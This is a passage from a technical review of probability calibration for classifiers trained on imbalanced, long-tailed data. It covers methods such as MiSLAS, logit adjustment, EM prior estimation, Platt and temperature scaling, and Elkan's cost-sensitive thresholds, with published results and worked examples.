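The full method, MiSLAS, combines LWS, mixup in the first stage, label-aware smoothing and an update to batch normalization. Batch normalization uses running averages of a network's internal signals. Averages computed on long-tailed data are wrong for balanced samples, so MiSLAS recomputes them in the second stage. The table shows the effect of adding each part in turn at an imbalance ratio of 100.

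| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LWS | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| Adding mixup in stage one | 44.2% | 22.5% |
| Adding the batch-normalization update | 45.3% | 22.2% |
| Adding label-aware smoothing | 47.0% | 4.8% |

The batch-normalization update mainly improved accuracy, while mixup and smoothing produced nearly all the improvement in ECE. MiSLAS also lets the last layer's weights change slightly in the second stage, so part of the final gain may come from that.

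Zhong and colleagues also compared smoothing with class-balanced weights in the second stage. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the weighted loss had an accuracy of 44.3% and an ECE of 20.2%, compared with 47.0% and 4.8% for smoothing. At a ratio of 10, the accuracies were close (62.5% with weights and 63.2% with smoothing), but the ECE was 13.9% with weights and 1.7% with smoothing. The weighted loss's high ECE at the lower ratio suggests overfitting, because the training and test class proportions differ much less there.

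#### Underconfidence on iNaturalist

On iNaturalist 2018, MiSLAS was underconfident, with an accuracy of 71.6% and an ECE of 7.7%. Smoothing was not the only cause, since LWS was also underconfident, both with mixup (9.4% ECE) and without it. cRT with mixup had an accuracy of 70.2% and an ECE of 1.8%.

A remedy for overconfidence on one dataset can therefore make a model underconfident on another. Zhong and colleagues used different smoothing strengths for different datasets, but they compared those strengths by accuracy, and the most accurate setting may not be the best calibrated.

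### Combining offsets with mixup

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, by Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues, averages the logits of three classifiers, called experts, which share most of their layers. Each expert trains with a different strength of logit adjustment, τ. On CIFAR-100-LT, τ is 0, 1 or 2, which correspond to the training set's class mix, a balanced mix and a reversed mix.

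An ideal expert's logit is log q_y − τ · log π_y, apart from a constant, where q_y is the true class probability under the training mix. The three experts' strengths τ average 1, so their averaged logits equal log q_y − log π_y. These are the right logits for a balanced mix, even though two of the three experts target other mixes.

The derivation requires each expert's adjusted logits, z_y + τ · log π_y, to give the true probabilities under the training mix. Aimar and colleagues call a weaker version of this condition the calibration assumption. If overfitting multiplies log q_y by a constant c, the averaged logits become c · log q_y − log π_y, and the correction is too weak because the best decisions would require an average strength of c instead of 1.

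An experiment on CIFAR-100-LT fits this account. With mixup, test error was lowest when the average strength was close to 1. Without mixup, the best strength was 1.25, as expected if overfitting had made the log-odds about 25% too large.

Mixup suits this method because it reduces overconfidence without changing the class mix, so the offsets remain correct. Aimar and colleagues averaged each expert's predictions over the balanced test set and found that mixup brought the averages closer to the intended class mixes. Larger values of mixup's parameter α make the blends more even, and the combined model's average prediction was closest to a balanced mix at α = 0.4.

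#### Separating the two errors

*Supplementary Material for Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* gives reliability diagrams for models with and without each remedy. The table lists the ECE at an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| Balanced Softmax | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| Three experts | 11.4% | 16.9% |
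| Mixup | 3.8% | 8.5% |
| Three experts with mixup | 6.8% | 4.1% |

On CIFAR-100-LT, Balanced Softmax lowered ECE by 8 points, but ECE was still 23.1% even though the method targets the balanced class mix of the test set. Using three experts lowered it to 16.9%. Their combined target is also balanced, so the further improvement probably came from averaging, which tends to reduce overconfidence. Adding mixup removed most of the remaining error. This is good evidence that much of the error left after Balanced Softmax's offset came from overfitting.

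Mixup alone also had a low ECE, even though it leaves the class proportions in the training data unchanged. On CIFAR-10-LT, it was better calibrated than the three experts with mixup, but its accuracy over five runs averaged 72.9%, compared with their 84.2%. Its ECE was probably low because mixup lowers confidence on all images, which can hide the overconfidence caused by the wrong class proportions. A low ECE on a balanced test set therefore does not prove that a model's predictions reflect the right class proportions.

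The combined model can also adapt to a known test mix. On a version of the CIFAR-100 test set in which the rarest training class was 50 times as common as the largest, converting the model's outputs to the test mix raised accuracy from 36.1% to 46.1%. On a version in which the largest training class was 50 times as common as the rarest, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 70.3%. Aimar and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests, not the calibration of the converted probabilities.

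#### Why published mixup results differ

Aimar and colleagues report an average ECE of 9.6% for mixup on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, while Xu and colleagues report 32.7%. Xu and colleagues' supplement gives an ECE of 10.8% for the first stage of MiSLAS, which also uses cross-entropy with mixup.

The training schedule may explain the outlier. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their mixup networks for the last 80 of 200 passes through the data. If they used unblended images for this, as in the last part of their UniMix training, the networks could have become overconfident again. The study also used a different α and a weaker penalty on large network parameters.

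Aimar and colleagues conclude that mixup variants that favor rare classes tend to sacrifice calibration. They compare their own ECE of 9.6% for ordinary mixup with published figures of 23.0% for UniMix with the prior-compensated loss and 33.6% for Remix, another variant. But both published figures come from Xu and colleagues, whose ordinary mixup network had an ECE of 32.7%. Compared with that network, which was trained under the same conditions, UniMix improved calibration and Remix left it nearly unchanged.

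### Accuracy without calibration in two 2026 papers

Some recent studies of long-tailed data, including Sarkar's comparison of losses, measure calibration, but others report only accuracy. *Beyond Static Costs* (Shinde, Shrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss whose class penalties change during training, depending on how often the network predicts each class, how large its logits are and how uncertain its predictions are. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100 averaged 48.9% over five runs.

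Shinde and colleagues do not report calibration error. Their loss has no fixed class weights or offsets, so we cannot use the formulas for reweighting and logit adjustment to predict which class proportions the model's probabilities reflect. Only direct measurement could show whether those probabilities are calibrated for a balanced test set.

The other paper, *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, describes a method that trains a network with Balanced Softmax, then freezes the features and retrains the last layer on balanced samples. The formulas predict a problem in the second stage, because it keeps the offsets based on the original class shares even though the samples are now balanced.

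The method predicts from the bare logits, so for an ideal model it corrects for the class mix twice, like logit adjustment with a strength τ of 2. At an imbalance ratio of 100, this would make the odds of the smallest class against the largest 100 times too high for a balanced test set. The actual shift could be smaller, because the second stage starts from the Balanced Softmax solution and may end before reaching this target.

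The accuracies moved in the predicted direction. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, retraining raised accuracy on tail classes from 19.9% to 25.1% and lowered it on head classes from 61.9% to 57.2%. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 40.7% to 41.1%, perhaps because overfitting had made the first correction too weak. On ImageNet-LT, tail accuracy rose by seven points, but overall accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.4%.

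The paper does not study calibration. Comparing ECE before and after the second stage would show how much the retraining changes it, and averaging the predicted probabilities over the balanced test set would show any shift towards the tail classes.

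## Correcting the probabilities after training

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts a trained model's predicted probabilities without changing the model. If a researcher knows how training changed the class proportions, the adjustment is simple arithmetic. Otherwise it requires labelled examples that the model did not train on, and tail classes have few examples to set aside.

### Corrections that need no fitting

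Fraud is so rare that fraud detectors often train on undersampled data. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, analyse what this does to predicted probabilities. If the researcher keeps every fraud but each genuine transaction only with probability β, the odds of fraud rise by a factor of 1/β. Reversing this gives

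p = β · p_s / (β · p_s + 1 − p_s)

where p_s is the probability from the undersampled model. With β = 0.01, a reported 50% becomes 1% and a reported 99% becomes 50%. The formula keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot undo any harm that discarding data did to the ranking. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi take up that problem in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*

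Political scientists met the same problem in data on wars, which can be thousands of times rarer than peace. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, correct a logistic regression by changing only its intercept:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − log [ (s / (1 − s)) · ((1 − τ) / τ) ]

Here s is the share of wars in the sample and τ is their share in the population. Suppose 0.5% of country pairs go to war in a given year, and a researcher collects every war and an equal number of peaceful pairs. The correction then lowers the intercept by log 199, or about 5.3.

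King and Zeng also warn that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, and they recommend corrections. Zelig, a statistics package for R, implements their small-sample correction and sampling correction separately. If the user does not supply τ, it makes only the small-sample correction. Someone who samples equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs and forgets τ therefore gets probabilities that assume half of all pairs are at war. Zelig also accepts a lower and an upper bound for τ.

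*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* gives a plug-in correction for random resampling in general. Intharah and colleagues report that it comes with a derivation relating the target probabilities with and without resampling. All these corrections are cases of the prior-shift formula, as are the inverse of the weighted loss and adding the log class shares back after logit adjustment. For two classes, they differ only in the factor by which training multiplied the odds of the rare class.

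| Change in training | Factor | A reported 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 in 100 common examples | 100 | 1.0% |
| Use each rare example 20 times | 20 | 4.8% |
| Give rare examples 99 times the weight | 99 | 1.0% |
| Sample equal numbers when the true share is 0.5% | 199 | 0.5% |

The correction removes the full shift that reweighting or resampling should produce in the predicted probabilities, even if the actual shift was smaller. That may be why it made the probabilities from some boosted trees worse after SMOTE.

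### Estimating an unknown class mix

A hospital may know the class mix of the training data but not how common the disease is among its own patients. Saerens and colleagues estimate the new mix from unlabelled cases, using the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Convert every case's probabilities with the prior-shift formula, using the current estimate of the new class shares. The first estimate is the training shares.
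2. Average the converted probabilities over all new cases. The averages are the next estimate of the class shares.

The procedure stops when the estimate no longer changes. For example, suppose a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives 180 of 1,000 new patients a 90% probability of disease and the other 820 a 10% probability. In the first round the conversion changes nothing, because the current estimate equals the training share of 50%. The average probability is

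0.18 × 90% + 0.82 × 10% = 24.4%

so the second round converts the probabilities for a prevalence of 24.4%. The 90% becomes 74%, the 10% becomes 3.5%, and the new average is 16.2%.

| Round | Prevalence assumed | Higher group | Lower group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 74% | 3.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 64% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 58% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
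| Final | 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |

Counting people is one way to check the final answer. At 10% prevalence, 100 of 1,000 people are sick and 900 are healthy. A test that is right for 90% of each group would flag 90 sick people and 90 healthy people, so half of those flagged are sick.

An older method solves for the prevalence π directly from the error rates. If the model flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and 18% of new patients overall, then 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18, which again gives π = 10%. Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods in their experiment with a network trained on balanced data. When the true share of the first class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the older method 18.1%. EM came closer at every other mix too. Correcting the probabilities with EM's estimates gave an accuracy of 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true shares.

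Both methods put the share too close to 50%. Overconfidence would push EM's estimate in this direction. If the model in the example had reported 99% and 1% for the same two groups, EM would have settled at a prevalence of 17% and left the higher group with a probability of 95%, when only half of its members were sick. The older method takes its error rates from the training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new cases. A network therefore needs to be checked for overconfidence before it is used to estimate a class mix.

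Saerens and colleagues also give a test of whether the mix has changed at all. With p_iy as the model's original probability of class y for case i, the statistic is

2 · Σ_i log [ Σ_y p_iy · (new share of y / training share of y) ]

If the mix is unchanged, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example it is about 440, far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. In their experiment, the test detected every changed mix in all ten runs and gave no false positives at the training mix. But the test assumes label shift, so a new scanner that makes every image look slightly more diseased could also produce a significant result.

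Sometimes the future class mix is known but the label shift assumption is doubtful. For example, a bank may have a forecast of next year's default rate without knowing whether defaulters will resemble past ones. Many corrections to the predicted probabilities would make their average match that rate. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) proposes two methods for choosing among these corrections, based on assumptions about the AUC.

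### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Fitted corrections learn the conversion from a calibration set, labelled examples that the researcher kept out of training. For two classes, Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds L of the reported probability:

corrected log-odds = a · L + c

Logistic recalibration corrects the model's log-odds by multiplying them by a slope a and adding an intercept c, both fitted with the same regression that yields the calibration slope. Class weights add a constant to the log-odds, so a = 1 and c = −log(weight ratio) would reverse their effect exactly. Correcting overconfidence requires a < 1.

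The widely used library scikit-learn fits the line in Platt scaling to the probabilities themselves, so it cannot reverse a constant shift in the log-odds. With a weight ratio of 99, a line that correctly turns a reported 50% into 1% and a reported 92% into 10% would turn a reported 99% into about 14% instead of 50%. In CalArena, a comparison of recalibration methods, Berta and colleagues found that Platt scaling on the probabilities made predictions worse on a large collection of tabular datasets, while Platt scaling on the log-odds was among the three best two-class methods overall.

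*Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* is about another limit of Platt scaling, which appears when the training data are undersampled. If the same model trained on all the data would have had a curved relation between its log-odds and the true ones, undersampling shifts the curve sideways without straightening it, and Platt scaling can only fit a straight line to it.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher reported probability never gets a lower corrected one. It sorts the calibration cases by reported probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-ranked group has the higher observed frequency. Six cases with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 get corrected probabilities of 0, 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. Such jumps are a hazard with rare classes. If the class is a disease, every patient who scores below the lowest-scoring sick person in the calibration set gets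 a risk of zero, and one later case of disease among them makes the log loss infinite. Berta and colleagues found that a version with straight segments instead of steps did better.

### Why one temperature cannot undo class weights

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, T, which the researcher chooses to minimize log loss on the calibration set. It works with any number of classes and never changes which class has the highest probability. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it.

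Temperature scaling cannot reverse class weights. With a weight ratio of 99, a patient whose true risk is 1% gets a reported risk of 50%. The log-odds of 50% are zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero, so the reported risk stays at 50%. A patient whose true risk is 10% gets a reported risk of 92%, which no temperature can bring below 50%.

Temperature scaling cannot correct the scan-sign model from earlier. The version calibrated for a balanced population reports a 92% risk for people with the sign and 47% for people without it, but at 1% prevalence the true risks are 10% and 0.9%. Most people lack the sign, so log loss improves if their 47% falls, and temperature scaling can lower it only by sharpening all predictions. The temperature that minimizes log loss is about 0.09, which gives a risk of 23% for people without the sign and nearly 100% for people with it. Subtracting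 log 99 from the log-odds would correct the predictions for both groups exactly.

Networks trained with class weights or balanced samples are often overconfident as well, so they need both repairs:

corrected logit of class y = z_y / T + log(π'_y / π_y)

Here π_y is the share of class y targeted in training, and π'_y is its share in the population where the model will be used. Only T needs fitting. The calibration set can have a different class mix from that population, provided the researcher uses the calibration set's shares for π'_y while fitting T and the population's shares afterwards. Like the other conversions, this one assumes label shift. It also assumes that a single temperature describes the overconfidence of every class.

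### Vector and matrix scaling

When the right offsets are unknown, they can be estimated from the calibration set. The table gives the corrected logit under each method, before the softmax, where L_y is the logarithm of the reported probability of class y.

| Method | Corrected logit of class y | Parameters | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | L_y / T | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | v_y · L_y + b_y | 2K | 200 |
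| Matrix scaling | Σ_j M_yj · L_j + b_y | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |

When every v_y equals 1, vector scaling is the prior-shift correction with offsets learned from data. Matrix scaling also lets the predicted probability of one class affect the correction for another. This helps if, for example, a model overestimates the probability of melanoma whenever it gives nevus a moderate probability.

In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) work out how complicated the correction has to be when the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution and the classifier is a logistic regression. If the classes have the same spread, matrix scaling is enough. If their spreads differ, the ideal correction also contains squares and products of the logits. In both cases, the class shares affect only the offsets b_y, as the prior-shift formula implies.

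A full matrix easily overfits a small calibration set. Structured matrix scaling therefore starts with temperature scaling and adds a factor and an offset for each class, as well as links between classes, with a separate penalty on the factors, the offsets and the links. These penalties weaken as the calibration set grows, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when data is scarce and approaches full matrix scaling as more becomes available.

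The penalties depend on the total number of calibration examples, so 1,000 examples of a head class weaken the penalty on a tail class's offset even if the tail class has only three examples. The penalties also pull offsets towards zero, so the method tends to underestimate a large change in class mix when there are few tail examples. If that change is known, it is better to convert the probabilities first and then fit the offsets to correct the remaining error.

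#### What CalArena compared

CalArena scores each method by its win rate, the share of competing methods it beats on a dataset by Brier score. Structured matrix scaling came first across the multiclass benchmarks. On image tasks it won almost 95% of comparisons, while the uncorrected models won fewer than 20%. Plain matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling despite its thousands of extra parameters. Recalibration helped little on two-class tabular data from classical models, where no method won much more than 60% of comparisons and the uncorrected models won about half.

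Each experiment fitted the correction on validation predictions and scored it on test predictions from the same dataset. The ranking is therefore a guide when the calibration data resemble the population of interest. It does not show how the methods perform when they are fitted on long-tailed data and tested on balanced data, or fitted on balanced data and used in a clinic where classes are imbalanced.

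#### Weights in the calibration loss

A researcher can also weight the examples while fitting the correction. *Scaling of Class-wise Training Losses for Post-hoc Calibration* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks tended to be worse calibrated when their loss varied more between classes. To even out these differences, its method multiplies each class's loss by a factor that grows with the size of that loss.

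For vector or matrix scaling, class weights in the calibration loss have the same effect as in training, because they change the class mix for which the fitted offsets are right. This is useful if each class's weight equals its target share divided by its share of the calibration set. Weights based on the size of the loss do not correspond to a class mix that the researcher chose. Temperature scaling has no offsets, so the weights only change how much each class influences the temperature T.

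### Methods for long-tailed data

Image researchers have mostly kept temperature scaling and adapted it to the tail. Islam and colleagues give each class its own temperature:

T_y = T + 0.1 · n_y / n_max

where n_y is the size of class y and n_max that of the largest class. The idea is to lower the logits of head classes, on which networks are most overconfident. The table compares the ECE of the uncorrected network with that of the two forms of temperature scaling.

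| Dataset | Uncorrected | One temperature | Class-dependent temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 10 | 18.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 32.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Places-LT, ratio 996 | 29.9% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-LT, ratio 256 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the common temperature. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, T is 2.01, so the temperatures range only from about 2.02 for the smallest class to 2.11 for the largest. If both of these classes have a logit of 10, the difference in temperature raises the smallest class's probability from 50% to 56% in a comparison of the two. If both logits are −10, it lowers that probability to 44%, and if both are zero, it has no effect. The offset for the change in class mix would be log 100 in all three cases, which would raise the probability from 50% to 99%.

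The main text does not give the class mix of the data used to fit T. The mix matters because networks trained on long-tailed data are more overconfident on balanced data, so a temperature fitted to balanced data will calibrate them better on a balanced test set than one fitted to a long-tailed sample.

#### Borrowing from similar head classes

Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, address exactly that difficulty. Their calibration set is a random fifth of the long-tailed data and their main test sets are balanced. They argue that the few images of a tail class give a poor picture of its variety, and that similar head classes can help to fill it in. On CIFAR-100, for instance, "woman" borrows mostly from "girl" and "boy". The algorithm has five steps:

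1. Describe each class by the mean and covariance of its training images' features, as if the features followed a normal distribution.
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance, which compares both means and covariances, from each tail class to every head class. Turn the distances into shares that sum to one, with the nearest head classes getting the largest.
3. Mix each tail class's mean and spread with the weighted average of the head classes'. The tail class keeps a share α of its own values, normally 0.998.
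4. Give each tail image in the calibration set a weight equal to its probability density under the mixed distribution divided by its density under the original one. Keep the weights between 0.3 and 5, and give every head image a weight of 1.
5. Fit one temperature by minimizing the weighted cross-entropy.

Images far from the centre of their class tend to get weights above 1. The network is more likely to misclassify those images, so the fitted temperature rises and confidence falls. The table gives the ECE on balanced test sets, except for MNIST (handwritten digits), whose test set is slightly imbalanced.

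| Dataset | Uncorrected | Plain temperature scaling | Chen and Su |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | 21.8% | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 50 | 17.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 10 | 8.4% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 10 | 20.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-LT | 10.2% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| MNIST-LT, ratio 100 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| MNIST-LT, ratio 10 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

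The method beat plain temperature scaling in every row but the last, but it is less clear that the borrowing caused the improvement. With α = 0.995 on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, ECE fell further, to 7.0%. When Chen and Su borrowed equally from all head classes, ECE still fell to 8.1%, so about four fifths of the gain over plain temperature scaling did not depend on finding similar classes. Any change that raises the temperature would help a network that is still overconfident.

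α is hard to choose in practice. Its best value varied with the imbalance ratio, and at a ratio of 10, values below 0.997 made the network underconfident. A user would need balanced labelled data to find the right value, and could use the same data to fit the temperature directly.

Chen and Su's weights also leave out the class shares. Under label shift, correcting from an imbalance ratio of 100 to a balanced test set requires weighting each image of the smallest class 100 times as much as one of the largest. Their weights instead compare two versions of the distribution within a class and never exceed 5. Chen and Su assume that a given image has the same class probabilities in long-tailed and balanced data, but under the prior-shift formula these probabilities differ wherever classes overlap. Their main comparison does not include a temperature fitted with class-share weights, or the offset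 followed by a temperature. Either would be a stronger baseline than plain temperature scaling.

### Calibration sets with few tail examples

In medicine, a calibration set can contain very few examples of a rare class. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, used 962 cervical smear images: 612 negative, 113 with low-grade lesions, 163 with high-grade lesions and 74 with carcinoma. They trained three networks with class-balanced sampling, then applied temperature scaling. Each calibration set was 15% of the training part of a cross-validation fold and kept the dataset's class proportions, so it had about 115 images, nine of them carcinomas.

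The three networks were underconfident, and temperature scaling cut their ECE from 7.3–8.5% to 0.4–1.3%. Two of the three temperatures were 0.25, the lowest value the search allowed, so a lower one might have fitted better.

Albzour and Lam connect the underconfidence with the balanced sampling. But balanced sampling needs to be corrected with offsets, because it makes the odds of carcinoma against a negative result 8.3 times too high for the dataset's mix. That should leave predictions of "negative" underconfident and predictions of "carcinoma" overconfident, and a single temperature sharpens both. The temperature could still lower ECE so much because the classes were easy to separate. The best network made three mistakes in 962 images, and raising confidence nearly always helps when nearly every prediction is right.

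The exceptions are the images that matter most. All the mistakes were confusions between high-grade lesions and carcinoma. A temperature of 0.25 turns a prediction of 70% carcinoma and 30% high-grade lesion into one of 97% carcinoma. Such cases barely affect ECE because almost two thirds of the images are negative.

Nine carcinomas would not have been enough to fit an offset well. When a two-class correction fits only an offset, the offset's standard error is at least about 1/√n, where n is the number of rare-class examples in the calibration set. With n = 9 this is 0.33, so the odds being off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction would not be unusual. The factor is 1.1 with 100 examples and 2.7 with only one, which is all that a calibration set would have if it got a fifth of the smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. An offset calculated from known sampling rates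 does not have this error.

The corrected probabilities also reflect the dataset's class mix, in which 17% of images show high-grade lesions. Albzour and Lam cite a screening programme in which 89% of samples were negative and well under 1% were high-grade. If 0.5% of that programme's samples were high-grade, an image that the model rates as equally likely to be negative or high-grade should get a 2% probability of a high-grade lesion. The clinic would need this second correction even if calibration looked good in cross-validation.

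### Choosing a correction

The choice of correction method depends on what the researcher knows about how training changed the probabilities, the class mix of the target population, and the labelled data available for calibration.

| Change made in training | Target mix | Labelled calibration data | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | None | Offsets from the prior-shift formula |
| Known | Unknown | None, but many unlabelled target cases | EM estimate of the mix, then the offsets |
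| Known | Known | Few tail examples | The offsets and one fitted temperature |
| Unknown, or only partly absorbed | Known | At least dozens of examples per class | Platt scaling for two classes, structured or vector scaling for more |
| Unknown, or only partly absorbed | Known | Few tail examples | Structured scaling with strong penalties, and wide error margins for the tail |

In the last two rows, the calibration set should have the target class mix. If it does not, the researcher can weight each example by its class's share in the target population divided by that class's share in the calibration set. A loss such as LDAM belongs in these rows even when its settings are known, because no class mix makes its probabilities correct. With two classes, however, an exact inverse is available. If the distribution of inputs within a class has also changed, the researcher needs labelled cases from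 the target population to find the right conversion.

Without labelled cases and without a record of how the model was trained, there is no basis for choosing.

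## Whether better accuracy on rare classes requires worse calibration

Class weights make a model find more rare cases at a 50% cut-off, and they also make it overstate the probability of the rare class. This looks like a trade-off, but there is a short argument that none is needed:

1. The best decision for an input depends on the input only through its true class probabilities.
2. A proper loss such as cross-entropy can estimate those probabilities.
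3. A developer can therefore train with the plain loss, keep the calibrated probabilities and change only the rule that turns them into decisions.

The first step is a mathematical result. The second is an empirical claim, and it is weakest for tail classes.

### Elkan's threshold

Suppose a missed disease costs 9 units, a false alarm costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with risk p, an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p and no alarm has an expected cost of 9p. An alarm is the cheaper choice when p exceeds

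threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold and a general version for when correct decisions also have costs. At a risk of 20%, raising an alarm costs 0.8 on average and not raising one costs 1.8. At 5%, the average costs are 0.95 and 0.45.

Elkan also shows how to build a threshold t into the training data of a learner that uses a threshold t₀. The number of negative examples has to change by the factor

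(t / (1 − t)) · ((1 − t₀) / t₀)

For t = 10% and t₀ = 50%, the factor is 1/9. A model trained on all the sick patients and one ninth of the healthy ones should make the same decisions at 50% as the plain model makes at 10%, but it reports a 10% risk as 50%. Elkan recommends training on the data as given and using the predicted probabilities to make decisions. If the cost ratio later falls to 4 to 1, the threshold rises to 20% and the model needs no retraining.

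The cost of an error can differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the whole amount, and if it approves a legitimate one, it earns 2% of the amount. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15% and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. A model with one class weight and a 50% cut-off applies the same threshold to all three.

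Balanced accuracy works the same way. At 1% prevalence, it weights a missed case 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, so the best threshold is 1%. Menon and colleagues show that with more than two classes, the best label is the class with the largest ratio of true probability to class share. By Bayes' rule, this is the class in which the input is most common, so the best label doesn't depend on the class mix.

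### Where plain training falls short

A proper loss guarantees correct probabilities only at its minimum, and networks may not reach it. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) averaged the probabilities that networks trained with plain cross-entropy predicted for the training images. The averages for tail classes were 72% below those classes' shares of the data on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, and 13% below on ImageNet-LT.

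This shortfall would not exist at the minimum of the training loss, because the last layer has an adjustable constant for each class, and the loss is lowest only when each class's average predicted probability equals its share of the training examples. The penalty on large parameters, the random cropping of images during training, or stopping training early could each explain the shortfall.

A shortfall that is the same for every input is easy to correct. A class that gets 28% of its proper share needs its odds raised by a further factor of about 3.5, which the *Prior2Posterior* correction can estimate. Errors that vary between inputs are harder to correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, show that a fixed offset for each class restores the best ranking when the required correction is constant within each class. For other cases, they add a second term that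 depends on the input and the competing classes. This term is also fitted after training and does not change the training loss.

Adjusting the threshold after plain training sometimes fails. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, the decision-tree program C4.5 often prunes its tree to a single leaf. Every case then gets the same probability, so no threshold can separate rare cases from common ones. The experiments Elkan cites support using little or no pruning and smoothing the probabilities in the leaves, so the problem can be fixed without rebalancing the classes.

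### Whether rebalancing improves the features

Rebalancing could still be worthwhile if it taught a network better features. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* by training the features and the classifier separately. They trained networks on ImageNet-LT with four sampling schemes, from ordinary to fully class-balanced sampling, then fitted new classifiers to each set of features.

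Rebalancing helped when the whole network was trained at once. Accuracy on the balanced test set was 44.4% with ordinary sampling, 45.1% with balanced sampling, and 47.2% with a scheme that moved gradually from the first to the second. But ordinary sampling produced the best features. Freezing those features and retraining only the last layer on balanced samples raised accuracy to 49.5%. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% on classes with fewer than 20 images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% on classes with more than 100.

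Letting the features change in the second stage lowered accuracy, to 48.9% when the last block of layers also trained and to 46.3% when the whole network did. Kang and colleagues conclude that imbalance might not be an obstacle to learning good features.

Later work mostly supports this. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, the augmentation method proposed in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reached 45.8% accuracy with balanced sampling and 47.2% with ordinary sampling and logit adjustment. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* found that retraining the last layer raised tail accuracy by nearly ten points on Places-LT, a long-tailed set of scene photographs, even though the first stage had already used a rebalanced loss. However, *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* cites evidence that balanced sampling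 can also produce good features when the images' content is closely tied to their labels.

These studies measured accuracy, not calibration. But Kang and colleagues kept the features fixed when they retrained the last layer, so a system can keep both the original and retrained versions of that layer. It can use the original to give probabilities for the training class mix and the retrained one to choose labels for balanced accuracy.

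### Adjusting during or after training

Kang and colleagues' main experiments varied the sampling, so they do not show how offsets inside the loss affect features. A more direct test is to compare logit adjustment during training with the same adjustment applied afterwards. If the offsets improved the features, training with them should give clearly higher accuracy than adding them after training.

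Menon and colleagues made this comparison on four datasets, and Zhu and colleagues repeated it on three. The table gives balanced accuracy, and the last column shows the part of the improvement over plain cross-entropy that adjusting afterwards achieved.

| Study and dataset | Plain cross-entropy | Adjusted afterwards | Offsets in the loss | Share of the gain achieved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
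| Menon and colleagues, CIFAR-10-LT | 72.8% | 77.4% | 77.7% | 94% |
| Menon and colleagues, CIFAR-100-LT | 38.4% | 41.8% | 43.9% | 61% |
| Menon and colleagues, ImageNet-LT | 46.9% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 82% |
| Menon and colleagues, iNaturalist | 61.3% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 93% |
| Zhu and colleagues, ImageNet-LT | 44.9% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 87% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Places-LT | 22.7% | 29.2% | 29.4% | 96% |
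| Zhu and colleagues, iNaturalist | 64.7% | 69.5% | 69.4% | 101% |

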